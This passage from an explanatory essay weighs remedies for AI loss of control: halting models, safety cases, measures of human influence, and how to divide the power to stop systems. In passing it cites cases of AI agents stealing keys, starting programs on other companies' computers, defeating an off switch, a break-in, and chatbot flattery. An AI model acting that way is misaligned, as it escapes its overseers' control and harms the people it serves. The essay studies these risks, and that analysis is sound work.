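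Halting a model also does not undo what it has done. Stolen keys still work until someone cancels them, and a program that an agent has started on another company's computer may keep running. That makes an earlier check useful, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

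Having a model refuse all requests after a fault is a good rule in a research laboratory, where a stop delays work and costs money, but it would be much more dangerous in a hospital whose staff could no longer work without the model.

### Measuring people's influence

If people lose control gradually, there may be no obvious moment to press an off switch, so they would need some other warning. A government could track how often courts overturn automated decisions and how much of its revenue comes from taxes on wages. It could also have each office work without AI for one week a year and record what the staff could no longer do. The study of clinicians was a small test of this kind, because it measured how well they worked without AI assistance.

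These measures are also proxies, so Goodhart's law applies to them. If a ministry rewarded officials for overruling AI more often, they might overrule harmless decisions and leave the important ones alone. The measures would be more useful as warnings than as targets, and someone would still need the power to act on them.

The table compares how the remedies would have worked in the earlier cases.

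| Case | Limit on search | Tested halting | Measures of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximiser | Probably prevents it | Prevents it only if the machine cannot defeat the switch | Miss it |
| Falling gold scores | Prevents most of the fall | Works if someone has a better measure than the proxy | Miss it |
| July break-in | Makes it less likely | Probably prevents it, if monitors cover the tests | Miss it |
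| Production Web | Works only if all major firms adopt it | Works early, while people can live without the firms | Could warn governments in time |
| Gradual disempowerment | Misses it | Misses it, because no system misbehaves | Could prevent it, if people act on them |
| Reliance on chatbots | May reduce flattery, but not convenience | Misses it | Help only if they also cover individuals |
| Self-sufficient machine economy | Delays it at best | Works only before machines can maintain themselves | Could warn people before then |

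Errors can also come from confusion, as with the AI that forgets its power plant for French poetry. A quantiliser would not prevent that error, and a fast stop would help only if the plant could shut down safely without the AI. Stix and colleagues similarly argue that pure malfunctions could cause loss of control even if researchers solved alignment.

### Who holds the switch

Control Room keeps models under OpenAI's control, not the public's. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) notes that the company's promise to "halt further development" at its highest level of risk is voluntary.

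Giving one public body the power to stop every AI system would solve that problem, but the body could then switch off the systems used by an opposition party or a rival country's hospitals. This would not count as loss of control under the EU code's definition, because someone could still direct, modify and shut down every model, even though everyone outside the body might have very little agency left.

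Barrett and colleagues include authoritarian control among the losses an analysis can aim to prevent. In their worked example, an intelligence agency uses AI agents to monitor chats. Better feedback would give the agency firmer control over its agents, but the people whose messages it reads would not benefit unless courts or voters could also correct the agency.

Dividing the power to stop systems reduces this risk, though it can make a necessary stop less likely. Suppose three independent officials each have a 90% chance of recognising a real danger and a 5% chance of ordering a stop for their own advantage. If any one of them can order a stop, they catch 99.9% of dangers, but the chance of an abusive stop is about 14%. If all three must agree, the chance of abuse falls to about one in 8,000, but they catch only 73% of dangers. A government could combine the two rules by letting any official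 order a one-day pause and requiring all three to extend it. Having a day to examine the evidence together should help them agree about real dangers. The arrangement protects people only while the officials remain independent and the public can replace them.
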